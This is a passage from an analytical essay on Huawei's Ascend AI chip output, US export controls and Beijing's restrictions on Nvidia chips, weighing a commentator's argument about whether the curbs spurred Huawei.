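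Larger systems also waste more of their computing power. In CloudMatrix, every chip can communicate with every other at the full speed of its links, which is less than half that of Nvidia's. Huawei can't maintain full speed between all 8,192 chips in its next system, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei says its latest networking lets a cluster of 100,000 chips achieve 35% of its theoretical performance, up from 20% (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*).

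### Total output

Systems with more chips use up the supply faster. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems. If each contains 384 chips, they use more than 384,000 910Cs, over half of what Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped in 2025. McGuire calculated that even under generous assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

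Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei will make 1.5 million. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's upper limit is 6%. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its share could stay around 1% until 2028.

Nobody outside Huawei knows exactly how many chips it makes. Estimates for 2025 ranged from the Commerce Department's 200,000 to SemiAnalysis's 805,000. But McGuire, using different assumptions, also arrived at about 4% for 2026 in his most generous scenario. The comparison with Nvidia would look much different only if Huawei were making several times as many chips as anyone believes.

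Huawei has enough demand for its Ascend chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and run its models on them. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole year's production of the chip. But leading Chinese developers still do most of their training on Nvidia chips.

### Selling Ascend abroad

Despite the shortage at home, Huawei wants foreign customers. In June, Patrick reported that the company was studying whether to use its newest chips in its Latin American cloud service, without giving a date (*Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). It has also looked at Malaysia and Egypt. In September it announced that it would rent out Ascend 950 computing power worldwide from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).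 Renting suits a company short of chips because it can serve foreign customers without shipping them hardware.

These customers would be taking a legal risk. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance presuming that someone broke US export rules in making the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, since the chips probably involved American technology and Huawei had no licence. Under those rules, anyone who then handles such a chip commits a further violation. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains that this in effect bans anyone in the world from using, selling, financing or servicing the chips. A company can try to rebut the presumption, but Crowell & Moring expects that to be difficult.

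The guidance doesn't name the 950, which came later. But the department called its list illustrative, and other advanced chips from Chinese companies may face the same presumption. The guidance has not stopped sales inside China, where Alibaba and ByteDance have both bought the 950PR. It may affect a cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil more, since such a company probably also needs American chips and the department could put it on the Entity List.

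## Did the restrictions spur Huawei to build its own chips?

Culpan thinks the restrictions did not spur Huawei to build its own chips, because China was determined to make its own long before the US restricted the company. He is right about the motive. But the restrictions also sent customers to Huawei who would rather have bought from Nvidia, and Culpan raises that part of the argument without answering it. In 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to keep those customers for Huawei, but Huawei couldn't make enough chips for them.

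### The case for selling to China

Culpan's main statement on the subject is his opinion post in Culpium about Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell some high-end chips to China. He doesn't name the chip, but it was almost certainly the H200, because he mentions an August essay about the US government taking a stake in Intel in 2025, and Trump approved the H200 that December. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) put the H200 at least a generation ahead of China's best technology. Trump's earlier reversal, in July 2025, covered only the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

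Culpan opposed the decision, but he first tried to make the strongest case for it. He starts by arguing that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent follow the market and want the best tools they can get, though outsiders can easily imagine the whole country making chips on Xi Jinping's orders. If these companies can buy from Nvidia, they will, and Huawei will lose the revenue it needs to catch up. Without Nvidia they have to settle for worse chips, but so do all their Chinese competitors.

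The case also relies on CUDA, Nvidia's software. Chinese developers who build their systems on it would find it hard to leave, so Washington could get concessions from Beijing just by threatening to cut them off. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, had said more crudely in July that the administration wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025). But Beijing can anticipate this plan. China had already watched Huawei lose access to TSMC, and the research firm Rhodium Group pointed out that the H20 deal did not fit with China's aim of shedding its dependence on the US.

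Culpan's last argument for selling is that if Chinese companies are going to spend billions of dollars a year on chips, the money might as well go to America. The US government tried to take a share. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to hand over 15% of their China sales in return for export licences. Jennifer Lind, an international relations expert at Dartmouth College, told the magazine that such deals were "ruinous for a functioning export control regime", because political whim was replacing careful judgement about Chinese military power.

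### Culpan's reply

Culpan writes that in 25 years of covering the industry, he has never seen a foreign company establish an unassailable position in China. Local companies have worked hard to replace foreign ones in everything from cars to pharmaceuticals, and Beijing has helped to push foreign companies out as soon as local ones could fill the gap. This is a good answer to the CUDA argument, since it means China's dependence on Nvidia would be temporary, but a weaker answer to the revenue argument. If Nvidia takes the best customers, local suppliers will need longer to fill the gap, and supporters of selling hope for that delay.

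Culpan also argues that China would use Nvidia's chips to help make replacements for them. Nvidia's cuLitho software library uses the company's processors to speed up the calculations needed to print a chip's patterns accurately. He is right that this would help Chinese chipmakers, but a chipmaker needs far fewer processors for this work than an AI company needs to train its models. China already has a great many Nvidia chips, so refusing to sell it more is unlikely to leave SMIC without enough for this purpose.

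Culpan's remaining argument is that China had been investing heavily in semiconductors for decades, so losing access to Nvidia might "raise the temperature a little" but would not change the course. Huawei's history supports this, since the company set up HiSilicon 15 years before the US put it on the Entity List.

But Culpan's reply is about what the Chinese government wanted, while the case he had just built was about what Chinese companies would buy. Companies like Alibaba had long bought foreign chips because they were better, regardless of the government's wishes. The restrictions could help Huawei by changing what Alibaba could buy, even if they didn't change Xi's mind.

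### DeepSeek and the chip ban

Culpan had already rejected a similar argument in February 2025. DeepSeek had just become famous for AI models that seemed to rival OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost, and many commentators concluded that US chip curbs had backfired by forcing the company to be efficient. Culpium's *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley* calls this reasoning "asinine".

Culpan's own explanation is that DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Such funds make money by finding the relevant part of a mass of data and ignoring the rest, and every dollar they spend on computing comes out of profits. DeepSeek's engineers brought the same habits to AI. One example is multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology site 36Kr that one of his young researchers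 had the idea after reviewing the mainstream designs, and that a team spent several months getting it to work.

Culpan also argues that if chip curbs had made Chinese companies efficient, DeepSeek's larger rivals Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance should have found its methods before it did. They didn't, and he thinks this is because they are big, hierarchical companies with more in common with Microsoft or Google than with a Chinese hedge fund. They built massive models from scratch because they could afford to.

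The comparison shows that chip curbs were not enough to make a company efficient. The curbs may still have affected DeepSeek, because a shortage may hurt a small company more than a giant one with deep reserves. Liang's story explains where the idea came from, but it doesn't rule out an effect either, since a company has more reason to have a team spend several months on saving memory if it can't just buy more chips.

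Liang's complaint about the ban is better evidence for Culpan. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, thought the company would be better off without the chip shortage, whatever it had learned from it. He told 36Kr that "the ban on high-end chips" held DeepSeek back and that money had never been the problem. In an earlier interview, he had said that researchers' appetite for computing power was endless and that DeepSeek would deploy as much as it could.

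But that point is about a company that uses chips, and Huawei sells them. Restrictions that hurt DeepSeek could help Huawei, and to some extent they have, since DeepSeek now plans to fill a data centre with Ascends.

### Huawei's new customers

Jensen Huang is sure that the controls helped Huawei. He said in 2026 that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before them, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that in May he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, and blamed the controls for pushing Chinese AI companies towards domestic suppliers. Huang wants permission to sell more chips, so he has a reason to stress the damage, but independent figures also show a large shift.

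The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, which gave it 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and had 28%. Other Chinese suppliers had much smaller shares, including 7% for Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and 5% for Cambricon, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

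These figures imply that Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by 270,000 at most. Huawei's gain could therefore account for at most about half of Nvidia's loss. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks also shipped more than the year before.

Some people put Huawei further ahead. Eric Xu, its chairman, said in September that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, although Huawei conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026, in Russian). *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) cites a projection by the brokerage Bernstein that gives Huawei about half the market and Nvidia about 8%. IDC's count for the first half of the year supports neither claim, though Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia since.

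Huawei has also had less success with the most demanding customers. Domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market by July, but Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Huawei wants Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Huawei will have to get much closer to that goal before developers who can still get Nvidia chips choose Ascend for training.

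### Beijing closes the door

Until 2025, it was mostly Washington that kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. But in September 2025 China told its major technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and when Trump approved the H200 for sale to China three months later, Beijing was slow to let it in.

The US began reviewing H200 export applications case by case in January 2026 and eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China. Most of the Nvidia chips in IDC's count must therefore have been other models or have reached China by other routes.

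Beijing relented slightly that summer. *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) described a plan to admit a limited number of H200s for companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek while continuing the broader campaign for self-reliance. The first deliveries arrived in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company apparently had US permission to buy up to 100,000 H200s, but the Chinese authorities required it to keep most of them outside the mainland.

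By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. Colette Kress, who ran the company for about two weeks between Huang's resignation and the announcement of his return, told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. She had no plans for further shipments and didn't explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip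 shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

The H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong have about two thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output that year will equal 880,000 H100s, and an H200 does arithmetic at the same rate as an H100, though it has more memory. Beijing was holding back this computing power when Chinese AI companies badly wanted it.

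Culpan expected the Chinese government to push out foreign companies once local ones could fill the gap. It acted against Nvidia even sooner, while Huawei was still far from able to do so. This also undermines the argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China, because Nvidia can't deprive Huawei of revenue if the Chinese government blocks the sales.

Still, Beijing might not have gone so far without the American controls. When the US imposed them in October 2022, no Chinese supplier could have replaced Nvidia, and an import ban would have crippled China's AI companies. The controls gave Huawei three years of orders that it would probably have lost to Nvidia. They also gave Beijing good reason to believe that China could suddenly lose an American supplier.

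### Leaks in the controls

Huawei would have won more orders if the controls had worked better. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China in public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures.

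Ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, account for some of that gap. But the servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, several times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales in the quarter before it stopped. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

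Washington has now moved against both practices. In November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule on remote access (BIS (2026)). Advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre anywhere uses them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

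If the rule works, it will make life harder for Chinese AI developers and lead more of them to use Huawei's chips. The US probably can't achieve the first without the second.

### Orders Huawei can't fill

Huawei already sells every Ascend chip it can make, so more orders would help it less than they would help most companies. Extra demand mainly lets it charge more, as it has for the 950DT. Higher prices also fund research, which partly supports the argument that the restrictions spurred Huawei to build its own chips. But Huawei can't use the money to buy EUV machines or TSMC's services, and it has trouble buying enough HBM.

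Customers and research money could not make up for Huawei's loss of the foundry. The first Ascend 910, in 2019, was a 7nm chip, and so was the 910C that Huawei was selling six years later. Nvidia's main AI chip was also 7nm in 2020, but by 2022 Nvidia had moved to a much denser TSMC process.

Huawei and SMIC have learned a good deal from working under the restrictions. SMIC has had far more practice making advanced chips with older machines than it would have if Huawei had stayed with TSMC, and Huawei has become very good at connecting large numbers of chips. Most of this skill compensates for a handicap, and Huawei would have needed it less if it could still use TSMC.

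Huawei's biggest lessons from the restrictions may have been in software. A programming platform improves when people use it, find what is broken and complain. Few developers would have put up with Huawei's CANN software if they could have had all the Nvidia chips they wanted. When DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Ascend, the engineers Huawei had sent to help learned in detail what their system couldn't do.

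Culpan therefore groups together two kinds of technology that affect Huawei differently when he claims that cutting China off from "better technology" can only stifle it. Huawei needs lithography machines, foundry services and HBM to make Ascend chips, and losing access to them has held it back, as he says. But Nvidia's accelerators compete with Huawei's chips, so China's loss of access to them has helped Huawei.

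If Washington wanted only to slow Huawei down, it would keep blocking the machines and memory and sell China as many Nvidia chips as Beijing would accept. Culpan would still object, because his main worry about the sales is what China could do with the chips. The H200s that took business from Huawei would also have given DeepSeek the computing power Liang said it lacked.
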